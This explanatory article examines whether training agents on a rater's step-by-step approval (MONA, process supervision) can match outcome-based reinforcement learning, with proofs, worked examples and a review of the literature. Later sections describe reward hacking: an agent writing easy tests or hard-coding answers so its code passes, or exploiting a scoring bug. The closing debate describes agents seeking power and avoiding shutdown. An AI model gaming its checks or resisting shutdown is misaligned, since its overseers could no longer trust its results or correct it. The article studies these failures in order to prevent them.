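# Whether rater foresight can replace outcome-based credit assignment

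## What does it mean to train on a rater's foresight instead of on outcomes?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent starts in some situation, its state, and takes a step, such as a chess move, a web search, or an edit to a file. Each step changes the state, and the agent keeps taking steps until the episode ends. Along the way it receives rewards, numbers that measure how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing a step in each state, so that the agent collects more reward.

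In many tasks, the only trustworthy reward comes late. A chess program's loss is known only when the game ends, and a coding agent may make two hundred edits before the software crashes. Reward based on what actually happened is called outcome reward. The alternative is to have a rater judge each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the episode, before anybody knows how the episode ends. The rater (some papers say "overseer") may be a person, a model or a combination of the two. The rater's score for a single step is called step approval. Its usefulness depends on rater foresight, the rater's ability to predict how much a step helps or harms what comes later.

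### A game with two moves

The other basic terms are easier to define with a numerical example. In this game, the agent first chooses between Plain and Sacrifice. After Plain it has one legal move, and after Sacrifice it has two, Obvious and Hidden. The agent receives all its reward on the last move.

| First move | Second move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | forced | 6 |
| Sacrifice | Obvious | 2 |
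| Sacrifice | Hidden | 9 |

The value of a state is the total reward to expect from there onward, given how the agent (or someone else) will continue. For example, the position after Sacrifice is worth 9 to a player who always plays Hidden next, 2 to one who always plays Obvious, and 5.5 to a beginner who tosses a coin between them. The advantage of a step is how much more reward it leads to, on average, than a given policy would get from the same state. For the coin-tosser, Hidden has an advantage of +3.5 and Obvious has an advantage of −3.5.

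Suppose the beginner also tosses a coin at the first move. Its average result is then 5.75, which gives Plain an advantage of +0.25 and Sacrifice −0.25. Outcome reward therefore pushes the agent weakly towards the wrong opening at first, but it pushes much harder towards Hidden at the second move, where Hidden beats Obvious by seven points. If the agent replies Hidden with probability *p*, the sacrificed position is worth 2 + 7*p*, which exceeds 6 once *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. From then on, the outcomes favour Sacrifice. If the agent is still trying the sacrifice by then, it ends up scoring 9 without anyone having known in advance that Hidden was good.

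### The credit assignment problem

The beginner's training required credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps deserve praise or blame for a later result. ElFadeel (2024) traces the term to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the problem more formally as using experience to approximate a measure of how much an action influences the result. One common measure is the state-action value, the total reward expected after taking a particular action in a particular state.

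The arithmetic is easy with three possible games, but not when an agent makes hundreds of decisions and gets one reward at the end. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, reports that, in practice, a reward at the end gives too much credit to the last step or too little to the intermediate decisions that mattered. Researchers are still working on this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers from about two and a half years, 56 of which it classes as core methods.

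A rater with good foresight would remove much of this difficulty. If the rater can tell when the sacrifice is made that it is worth 9, training doesn't have to infer this from thousands of finished games.

### Where the score comes from, and how far back it reaches

Whether the score comes from a realised outcome or a rater's prediction is a separate design choice from whether training passes later scores back to earlier steps, though discussions of the subject often treat the two as one. Full-horizon training passes scores back, so later rewards strengthen or weaken the steps that led to them. In step-wise training, also known as myopic optimization, each step is strengthened or weakened only by its own score.

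The phrase "process supervision" causes some of the confusion. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines outcome supervision as feedback on a final result, and process supervision as feedback on each step in a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). That definition doesn't specify whether a high score for the ninth step also reinforces the second step.

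*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) separates the two choices experimentally. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. In one experiment, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code is scored on whether it passes the first model's tests. Both training runs use the same scores. In full-horizon training, a high score for the code also reinforces whatever choice of tests made the code easy to write. In step-wise training, the model learns to write tests only from the rating of the tests.

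Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of training.

| | Score from what actually happened | Score from a rater's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Later scores also train earlier steps** | Ordinary RL on outcome reward | RL with step-level rewards |
| **Each step learns only from its own score** | Greedy training on immediate reward; scoring a step by playing the episode out | RLHF on single replies; MONA |

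Real systems often combine the approaches in the top row. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes a method, MT-GRPO, in which an early turn gets credit both from its own score (for the quality of a search, say) and from a share of the final result. *TRACE* (2026) likewise adds feedback on each turn to outcome-based training. Methods like these use step scores to make credit assignment more precise while keeping outcome reward as the ultimate objective.

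In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's replies, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If each reply is one step and the episode ends there, there is no later score to pass back, so any consideration of what the reply will lead to has to come from the rater. Single-reply RLHF therefore falls in the bottom right cell more or less by default, while MONA puts long episodes there on purpose. Training on whole conversations, and letting ratings of late replies strengthen early ones, would move RLHF to the top right cell.

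The bottom left cell contains the fewest methods. One is a greedy agent, which maximises only immediate reward and learns nothing about the first move of the two-move game, because both first moves give zero reward. A less obvious method lets a frozen copy of the agent play on from each step and uses the result as that step's score. Farquhar and colleagues also tried this. The training algorithm passes nothing back, but the score already contains information about what happened later. In the extreme case, a rater plays out the real episode, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as RL, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary RL. Training on foresight alone therefore requires both a rater who does not see the results and an algorithm that does not carry later scores backwards.

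Farquhar and colleagues also define intermediate versions, in which training counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later ones.

### The MONA objective

In ordinary RL, the best action *a* in state *s<sub>i</sub>* is the one that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v(s_{i+1})\right]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *v* is the value of the next state: the expected sum of all later rewards, sometimes with a discount for distant ones. All of the agent's concern for the future sits in the second term. Deleting it produces the greedy agent. MONA deletes it and puts a rater's judgment in its place:

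$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \,\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, which is the rater's estimate of how much the action improved prospects for the rest of the episode. The agent maximises this sum one step at a time. It can still learn far-sighted behaviour, as long as the rater considered the distant future when scoring.

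Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on observing what the action led to, but they leave most other choices to the designer. Approval could come from a hand-written rule, a learned model of human preferences, a prediction market, or a research project that takes far longer than the action itself. The agent may also explain its reasons before the rater decides.

A rater who predicts how useful a step will be has to assume that somebody takes the remaining steps, as the definition of value also does. The more cautious approach is for raters to judge whether the step would help if they finished the task themselves. They can also predict how useful it will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second approach to be right often, since evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one and carrying it out, and they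 built the approval in their main experiments this way.

### Where the idea came from

Farquhar and colleagues name approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, as an earlier statement of a similar target. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving an agent a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it. He also noted a drawback, which is that the agent could miss actions an optimal agent would take, whose consequences the overseer would welcome but could not have anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues also cite related research on training agents with human feedback, including 2012 work that optimised the feedback myopically and a 2017 finding that the feedback people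 give often already reflects foresight.

In 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, based a programme on this contrast. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes a spectrum from systems that people build from understandable sub-tasks, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to systems that developers optimise end to end on final results. For example, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions trains on returns and learns the decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. Ought claimed little novelty and gave most of the credit to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

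Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the idea later that year in a version closer to MONA. Byrnes (2023) reconstructs this version in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The AI thinks inside a sealed environment, for hours if needed, and then proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email. For a small fraction of proposals, the developers stop and audit the step without carrying it out. They then update the model on that evaluation, and the update applies only to what the model did since the previous step ended. The thinking between steps can be completely opaque to people, whereas Ought emphasized small, readable pieces.

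To show how odd this training is, Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes that the world will end just before they send an email, and that their boss will then judge that email alone. The world doesn't end, and the employee believes the same thing about the next email. An email's real consequences can matter only through the boss's guess about them. In January 2025 Byrnes added a note to his essay saying that people now also call the idea MONA.

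One reason not to train on outcomes is that for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcome data is expensive or even impossible to gather, as Ought points out. Another is that where outcomes are measurable, a capable agent may learn to game the measurement, possibly through multi-step reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high score by an undesired strategy that needs two or more steps to work together.

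### The claim in two strengths

In the two-move game, a rater could score each first move by how the game would go if the rater played the rest. A rater who does not see what Hidden achieves would play Obvious after Sacrifice, and so would give Plain a 6 and Sacrifice a 2. An agent that follows those scores opens with Plain and never gets the 9. A rater who sees what Hidden achieves would give Sacrifice a 9 before anyone has played a game to the end.

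The weak form of the claim is that a good enough rater gives a training signal as good as outcome reward. This is a mathematical claim, and Farquhar and colleagues prove one version of it, for a rater whose approval equals the value of the next state under optimal play.

The strong form of the claim, which no theorem can settle, is that real raters are good enough, or that developers can make them so, on the long tasks people want agents to do. In a small follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) suggests that the central engineering problem is now to build learned approval models that keep enough foresight without letting reward hacking back in. Byrnes is more pessimistic and doubts that an AI trained this way could get anything significant done.

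## When are step ratings mathematically equivalent to outcome reward?

A rater who gives Sacrifice a 9 is reporting what the resulting position is worth to a player who makes every later move perfectly. This value is *V\*(s)*, the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state *s* onward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval always equals *V\** of the next state, step-wise training produces a policy that is also the best one by outcome reward. They describe the theorem as an existence proof. It shows that step ratings can contain all the information the agent needs, but it doesn't show where a rater would get such ratings.

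### A rater who knows the optimal values

The agent trains on the MONA objective, and the theorem judges the result by the immediate reward *r<sup>I</sup>* alone, added up over the episode. Approval is "ideal" if

$$r^{A}(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s_{i+1})\right]$$

where the expectation allows for steps with uncertain effects. Farquhar and colleagues call this an "ideal foresight advantage function", which is a slightly confusing name, since the formula gives a value and subtracts nothing from it.

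The proof is easiest to follow backwards from the end of an episode. On the last step there is no future, so the agent does best by taking the highest immediate reward, and the training objective tells it to do that. Now suppose that the agent already plays perfectly from some later step onward. One step earlier, action *a* will earn *r<sup>I</sup>(s, a)* at once and then *V\** of whatever state comes next. That sum is exactly the score the agent trains on, so picking the best-rated action is again optimal. Repeating the argument takes it back to the first move. Farquhar and colleagues get there faster by noting that the training objective is the same as the Bellman optimality condition, the standard test for an optimal policy:

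$$\pi^{*}(s) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s')\right] \right)$$

Here *s′* is the next state. In the two-move game, Plain scores 0 + 6 and Sacrifice scores 0 + 9. On the second move, Hidden scores 9 + 0 and Obvious scores 2 + 0. The agent learns Sacrifice and Hidden separately. Unlike the beginner who trained on outcomes, it can learn to prefer Sacrifice before it learns to play Hidden well, because the rating already assumes perfect play.

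The ratings don't have to be these exact numbers. A step-wise agent only compares actions within the same state, so adding an amount that depends only on the state doesn't change its choices. For example, subtracting *V\*(s)* gives the optimal policy's advantages, which are 0 for Sacrifice and Hidden, −3 for Plain and −7 for Obvious. The best available step always gets 0, and every mistake gets a negative number showing how much worse it is than the best step.

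### Turning ratings back into rewards

It is also possible to go the other way and turn any set of step ratings into an ordinary reward. Let *M(s, a)* be the whole score that a step receives, immediate reward and approval together. Define

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (in the two-move game it is 1), and the second term is zero after the final step. This is the Bellman equation with its terms rearranged. If an agent trains on *R* with full-horizon training, the best total it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* comes out as *M(s, a)*, so its best policy is to take the highest-rated action everywhere. That is also what a step-wise agent learns from *M* directly.

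With the ideal ratings, the formula recovers the original game's rewards. Sacrifice gets 9 − 9 = 0, Plain gets 6 − 6 = 0, and all the reward arrives on the second move.

The rater who would follow Sacrifice with Obvious scores Plain 6 and Sacrifice 2, while the second moves get their real rewards. The formula then gives Sacrifice a reward of 2 − 9 = −7, so Sacrifice followed by Hidden is worth −7 + 9 = 2 in the converted game, while Plain is still worth 6. Full-horizon training on this reward will find Plain, reproducing the rater's mistake. Every scheme of step ratings is therefore equivalent to some ordinary reward, but that reward matches the real task's only if the ratings are accurate.

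Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimization, used this conversion in 2020 to argue that step-wise training has no special status, because every step-wise setup has a full-horizon equivalent with the same best policy. The conversion has little practical use. It requires taking a maximum over every action available in the next state, which may be impossible to compute when there are very many actions. The step ratings also already provide credit assignment, which an agent trained on *R* has to work out again.

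When outcomes are available, the formula can be used to check the ratings. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which each step has only one possible effect. Its algorithm uses the formula to convert its current value estimates into step rewards, adds these up over an episode, and penalises the estimates if the sum differs from the observed outcome. The mistaken ratings above would fail this check the first time anyone played Sacrifice and Hidden, because they imply a total of 2 and the actual reward is 9, but the error can't be detected without observing that reward.

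### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

A developer might want to use a rater's judgments as hints while still training the agent to achieve good outcomes. This is an old idea in reinforcement learning called reward shaping, and it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in seminar slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal to speed up learning. Moving forward and then back now gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the agent gets more reward by repeating these moves forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that this had happened in their bicycle simulation, where the agent rode in circles with a radius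 of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the repair in 1999. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they attach a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state, and pay the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On the bicycle, moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back now costs 3, and a loop gains nothing. In general, the bonuses cancel along any path. With γ = 1, an episode that visits *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> and then ends earns

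$$\left[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \left[\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \left[0 - \Phi(s_3)\right] = -\Phi(s_1)$$

if the potential at the end is zero. Every episode from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the best. This holds for any potential at all, including a ridiculous one. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out on top (apart from rescaling the rewards). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

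A good potential does help the agent learn faster. Klassen notes that setting Φ equal to *V\** would make learning easy, since the shaped reward already accounts for the entire future. Each step's shaped reward would then equal its advantage under the optimal policy, the same 0, −3 and −7 as before, and the agent could simply choose the step with the highest immediate reward. Ng, Harada and Russell tried rougher estimates in grid worlds, such as the distance to the goal corrected for the chance of slipping, and found that these could cut learning time substantially.

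Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that instead starts with Q-values based on the potential. Q-values are an agent's estimates of the total reward that follows each action in each state. If a rater's judgment enters as a potential, it therefore serves as an initial estimate that the agent can correct through experience.

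Modern systems use the form of this result more often than they meet its exact conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, scores a stretch of work by how much it improves the outcome score of a probe, which tests what the agent could achieve from its current state. This score is a difference of potentials, but the method then normalises scores across groups of episodes, and the probe only approximates the value of a state. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to argue that its design is sound and does not claim an end-to-end guarantee.

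### Why a weak player's advantages are good enough

Assuming that a rater knows *V\** is a strong assumption, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a result that doesn't need it. The rewards for individual steps can be the advantages of any policy μ, however poor. With full-horizon training, the best policy under these rewards is also the best policy for the original task.

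Their proof rests on the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It follows from the same cancellation as shaping. Write *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*) for the total reward that μ expects from state *s*. The advantage of a step over μ is

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\mu}(s')\right] - V^{\mu}(s)$$

This is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus, with *V*<sup>μ</sup> as the potential. Now let some other policy π play an episode of *H* steps, and add up the advantages of its steps. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus *V*<sup>μ</sup> at the start. Averaging over episodes gives

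$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where *J* is the expected total reward of a policy. Nothing π does can change *J*(μ), so the policy that collects the most advantage also collects the most reward.

In the two-move game, let μ be the rater who opens with Plain and would follow Sacrifice with Obvious. This rater expects 6 from the start and 2 after Sacrifice. The advantages are 0 for Plain, −4 for Sacrifice, 0 for Obvious and +7 for Hidden. The table adds up these advantages and, separately, the rater's Q-values, which are the totals the rater would expect after each move.

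| Line of play | Outcome | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, then the forced move | 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Sacrifice, then Obvious | 2 | −4 + 0 = −4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Sacrifice, then Hidden | 9 | −4 + 7 = 3 | 2 + 9 = 11 |

Each line's advantages sum to 6 less than its outcome, so the sums rank the three lines correctly. Full-horizon training on them finds the sacrifice, even though the rater thinks it is a blunder. The sacrifice also gets credit for the +7 on the second move, which outweighs its own −4.

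In step-wise training, the agent doesn't use later scores to update earlier moves. It compares 0 for Plain with −4 for Sacrifice and opens with Plain. It learns to play Hidden if it ever reaches the position after Sacrifice, but this doesn't change its first move. The theorem therefore supports methods like MONA much less than it first appears to. A weak player's step ratings recover the best policy only if training uses later scores to update earlier moves, which MONA is designed to prevent.

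The rater may play badly, but the advantages must also be accurate about how that bad play would turn out and about the reward for Hidden. Jia and colleagues assume access to a verifier or the ability to play out episodes, and they describe estimating a step's advantage by letting μ continue from there and recording the result. The +7 then comes from an observed result. If a rater failed to see the point of Hidden and guessed −1, that would leave the whole line at −5, and no training algorithm could recover the 9 from those scores alone.

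### Q-values can fail where advantages succeed

In the last column of the table, the wrong opening scores higher, 12 to 11. A Q-value equals the advantage plus *V*<sup>μ</sup> of the current state, and the *V*<sup>μ</sup> terms don't cancel when training adds up Q-values over an episode. The agent therefore earns a bonus for passing through positions the rater values highly, on top of the reward for what it achieves there.

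Jia and colleagues use a small example of their own to prove that this can happen. From the starting state, one action leads to state *b* and the other to state *c*, and neither gives a reward. In *b*, the best action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In *c*, the rewards are 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to *b* but takes the inferior action in either state, so the value of *b* under μ is 0 and the value of *c* is 1/2. Summing μ's Q-values along the best path through each state gives 0 + 1 = 1 for *b* and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for *c*. Training on Q-values therefore leads the agent to *c*, where it gets a reward of 2/3 instead of the achievable 1. The advantages sum to 1 for *b* and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for *c*, which correctly ranks *b* higher. Here too, a step-wise agent using the advantages would wrongly go to *c*, because that step scores 1/2 and going to *b* scores 0.

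Jia and colleagues call the use of approximate Q-functions as step rewards, which was widespread in training language models, theoretically incorrect.

Even perfect Q-values can mislead a full-horizon agent. Suppose one option pays 10 immediately and nothing afterwards, and another pays nothing now and 6 on the next step. The optimal Q-values along the first route are 10 and 0. Along the other they are 6 and 6, for a total of 12, because the late reward counts once when the agent heads towards it and again when it arrives. A step-wise agent with the same ratings compares 10 with 6 and chooses correctly. Whether a step score is valid depends on what the training algorithm does with it:

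| Step score | Full-horizon training | Step-wise training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages of the best policy | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
| Q-values of the best policy | can fail | finds the best policy |
| Advantages of a weaker policy | finds the best policy | can fail |
| Q-values of a weaker policy | can fail | can fail |

Farquhar and colleagues' ideal approval belongs in the second row because it is the immediate reward plus the optimal value of the next state, which is the optimal Q-value. Using a MONA rater's scores unchanged as rewards in ordinary RL could produce a worse agent, even if the rater were perfect.

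### How much data each signal needs

Two signals can have the same best policy but require different numbers of episodes to find it. In their other main theorem, Jia and colleagues challenge the usual expectation that outcome reward is far less efficient than step ratings because it gives only one number for a long episode. The theorem applies to offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

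Their method is simple. They look for a reward function that assigns a number to each step such that the numbers add up, as closely as possible, to the recorded total of each episode. They then use that function to fill in the missing step rewards and run any standard offline algorithm on the result. If the true reward function is among the candidates, the error in judging a policy is at most of the order of

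$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded episodes, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted probability of failure. For a fixed error, this bound asks for eight times as many episodes when the episodes become twice as long. That is a real cost, but a polynomial one, and Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data is no harder to learn from than step data up to factors of this kind. They suspect that any gap people see in practice comes from the algorithms.

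The bound weakens as *C*, the coverage coefficient, grows. *C* measures how much more often the policy of interest takes some action in some state than the recorded episodes do. If the policy relies on an action that is very rare in the data, *C* is so large that the bound is useless. The simplest version of the theorem requires good coverage for every policy the algorithm might choose, while a more cautious algorithm in the paper requires it only for the best policy.

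Earlier analyses needed the data to cover entire sequences of steps, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose an episode has twenty yes-or-no choices, and the recorded agent tosses a coin for each one. If the state is the number of choices made so far, every action appears in half the episodes, and *C* is 2. Any particular sequence of twenty choices appears in only about one in a million episodes. The theorem needs only the coverage of individual states and actions that *C* measures. This is enough because many different histories pass through the same state. If a reward function gave too much reward to early steps and too little to late ones, its errors would have to cancel for every combination of beginning and ending, which is impossible if those errors vary much.

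This advantage disappears if no two histories share a state. Jia and colleagues note that when a language model's actions are single tokens (words or pieces of words) and its state is all the text so far, covering states is essentially the same as covering whole sequences. The equivalence is therefore weakest for token-level language models, a setting where people want to use it.

In the theorem, "step data" means a record of the reward each step produced at the time. In the two-move game, that record would be 0 for Sacrifice and 9 for Hidden, which gives the learner no information it couldn't get from the final score. A rater who writes 9 next to Sacrifice is instead giving the result of planning ahead. Jia and colleagues don't compare outcome data with that kind of rating, so their theorem doesn't rule out that good foresight would reduce training.

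For agents that gather their own data by exploring, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from outcomes almost as efficiently as existing methods learn from step rewards, provided that some fixed distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The simpler approach of fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely in this setting because the agent may get stuck collecting uninformative episodes, so their algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together.

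They also construct a family of two-step tasks in which the agent knows how its actions change the state and has to learn a reward that depends on *d* unknown numbers. To reach a given accuracy, it needs roughly *d*² episodes if it sees the reward for each step, but a number that grows exponentially in *d* if it sees only the total. Learning efficiently from step rewards in these tasks depends on a mathematical structure in the reward that is lost when the two rewards are added together. So outcomes are not always as informative as step-level feedback, even when episodes are very short.

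### What the rater has to know

Step-wise training is guaranteed to be optimal only if the rater ranks a best action highest in every state the agent reaches. This requires slightly less than knowing *V\** exactly. In the two-move game, the rater only has to know that the sacrificed position is worth more than 6. But to know that, the rater must have found Hidden or have another good reason to believe that a strong reply exists.

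Small rating errors are tolerable in short episodes. Suppose every rating is within ε of the optimal Q-value and the agent takes the highest-rated step. That step can be worse than the best one by at most 2ε, since the rater may overrate it by ε and underrate the best one by ε. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss over *H* steps is at most 2ε*H*. If a coding agent makes 200 edits and scores 1 for working software and 0 otherwise, ratings accurate to within 0.001 limit the loss to 0.4. With ratings accurate to within 0.01, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Real errors may well cancel or fall on edits that hardly matter, but this worst-case bound is useful in long episodes only if the rater is very precise.

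An imperfect rater is still useful, because accurate ratings based on the rater's own play produce an agent at least as good as the rater. But the rater can't match outcome reward in general without knowing the optimal values, or at least the choices they imply. Working those out is the credit assignment problem, which the rater has to solve before the agent's training can benefit.

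## If the two signals are equivalent, what is gained by leaving outcomes out?

A rater with perfect foresight does all the work of credit assignment, and the agent then learns what outcome reward would have taught it anyway. Anyone who favours step approval on safety grounds therefore faces a dilemma:

1. In step-wise training, the agent learns to take whichever action the rater scores highest.
2. If the scores match the true consequences of every action, the highest-scored actions are the ones outcome reward would favour.
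3. The scores then encourage any dangerous behaviour that outcome reward encourages.
4. If the scores don't match the consequences, the agent sometimes passes over actions that would have worked better, which makes it less capable.
5. So step approval is either as dangerous as outcome reward or produces a weaker agent.

The phrase "true consequences" is the problem, because outcome reward is a measurement and can differ from what the designers wanted. A rater who forecasts the measurement perfectly will reproduce its faults, but one who forecasts whether the designers would like the result may not. The fourth premise has a similar gap, because passing over a high-scoring action is a loss only if the action deserved its score. The argument therefore depends on cases where an agent scores well by doing something undesirable.

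### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide these cases into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. A hack is multi-step if the high total reward requires at least two of its steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to.

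Suppose that in the two-move game, the 9 for Hidden comes from a bug in the scoring software. Exploiting the bug takes both Sacrifice and Hidden, so it is a multi-step hack.

Both kinds can occur in the programming task where a model writes tests and then code. In the two-step version, the model writes correct but very easy tests, then writes code that passes them without solving the problem. In the one-step version, it reads the tests while writing the code and hard-codes each expected answer.

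Suppose the rater gives easy tests and thorough tests the same score of 1, since both are correct, and the code then scores 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. A full-horizon agent compares totals of 2 and 1.6, and learns to write easy tests. A step-wise agent compares only the scores for the tests themselves, which are equal, so it has no reason to prefer easy tests even though the rater didn't spot the trick. However, step-wise training doesn't discourage the hard-coded answers, because that trick and its reward both fit inside one step.

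Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good trade because multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more sequences to check, since ten options at each step allow 100,000 different five-step plans. Early steps can also undermine the checks on later ones, or lead to situations that no human has encountered. But the trade only works if each step is short enough that the rater can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Nobody knows how short that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

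### What the incentive theorem proves

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper makes the agent's indifference to later rewards precise. It relies on a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decision, facts about the world, and the quantities the agent is supposed to maximise (utility nodes). An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

The definition of an incentive comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable *X* if its decision can make a difference to its expected utility through *X* alone. Formally, there must be some alternative decision *d* for which every optimal policy π\* satisfies

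$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid o\,\right]$$

where *o* is what the agent has observed, *U* is its utility, and *U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub>* is the utility it would get if *X* took the value that *d* would have caused and the decision's other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through *X*, to a utility node.

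Their example is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how much the user clicks. If the system trains on clicks, it therefore has an incentive to change the user's opinions. It might promote posts that stir strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The fix is to train on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changes in opinion no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA.

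In the diagram for ordinary RL, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on until the end of the episode. Every state produces a reward that counts, so chains run from the action through all later states to their rewards. In the diagram for MONA, actions still affect all later states, but only an action's immediate reward and its approval count towards training it. Both depend on the state the action directly produces, so no chain through later states reaches a reward that counts. The theorem follows that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state it directly produces and over that step's reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all of them.

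In the recommender example, this benefit is easily lost. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions, not with opinions changed by earlier posts. If the model included those changes, it would forecast actual clicks more accurately, but the manipulation would return.

The same is true of MONA. Suppose that approval equals the optimal value of the recorded reward, including any bugs. The incentive theorem still applies, because the rater worked out the values in advance and no later state affects them. But the optimality theorem also applies, so the agent behaves exactly like a perfectly trained outcome-based agent. In the two-move game, it opens with Sacrifice, because the rater gave that move a 9, and then exploits the bug. It still has no control incentive, in the technical sense, over what happens after its first move.

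A hack can still occur without a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores side effects, so every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way even when there is no incentive to change it. The theorem only rules out training that strengthens an action because of later consequences the rater failed to foresee.

### Ngo's objections

In his 2020 critique of step-wise training, Ngo argued that approval is only useful for training a competent agent if it estimates outcomes. The supervisor has to predict what an action will lead to and judge how good that would be, and it would be easier to wait and see the result. People can judge a speech better after seeing the audience's reaction, and a startup idea better after someone has tried it. Ngo accepted that nobody can wait for the results of plans lasting decades, so some prediction is unavoidable.

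He also argued that step-wise training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. "Step-wise" describes how scores change the agent and doesn't limit the agent's reasoning before it acts. If the scores reflect an action's long-term value, an agent that plans far ahead can work out which actions will score well, so training favours planning. His conversion of step ratings into ordinary rewards supports the same conclusion.

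Ngo and Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, debated this question using the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent gets a point for each berry, it has reasons to acquire resources, gain influence and avoid being switched off, because these help with collecting berries and with almost any other goal. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals. Ngo asked what happens if a supervisor instead approves actions to the extent that they should lead to more berries. If the supervisor's predictions are right, the agent learns the same subgoals.

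Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo answered that a reward function can also penalise unauthorised power-seeking, if the supervisor can notice it equally well in both cases.

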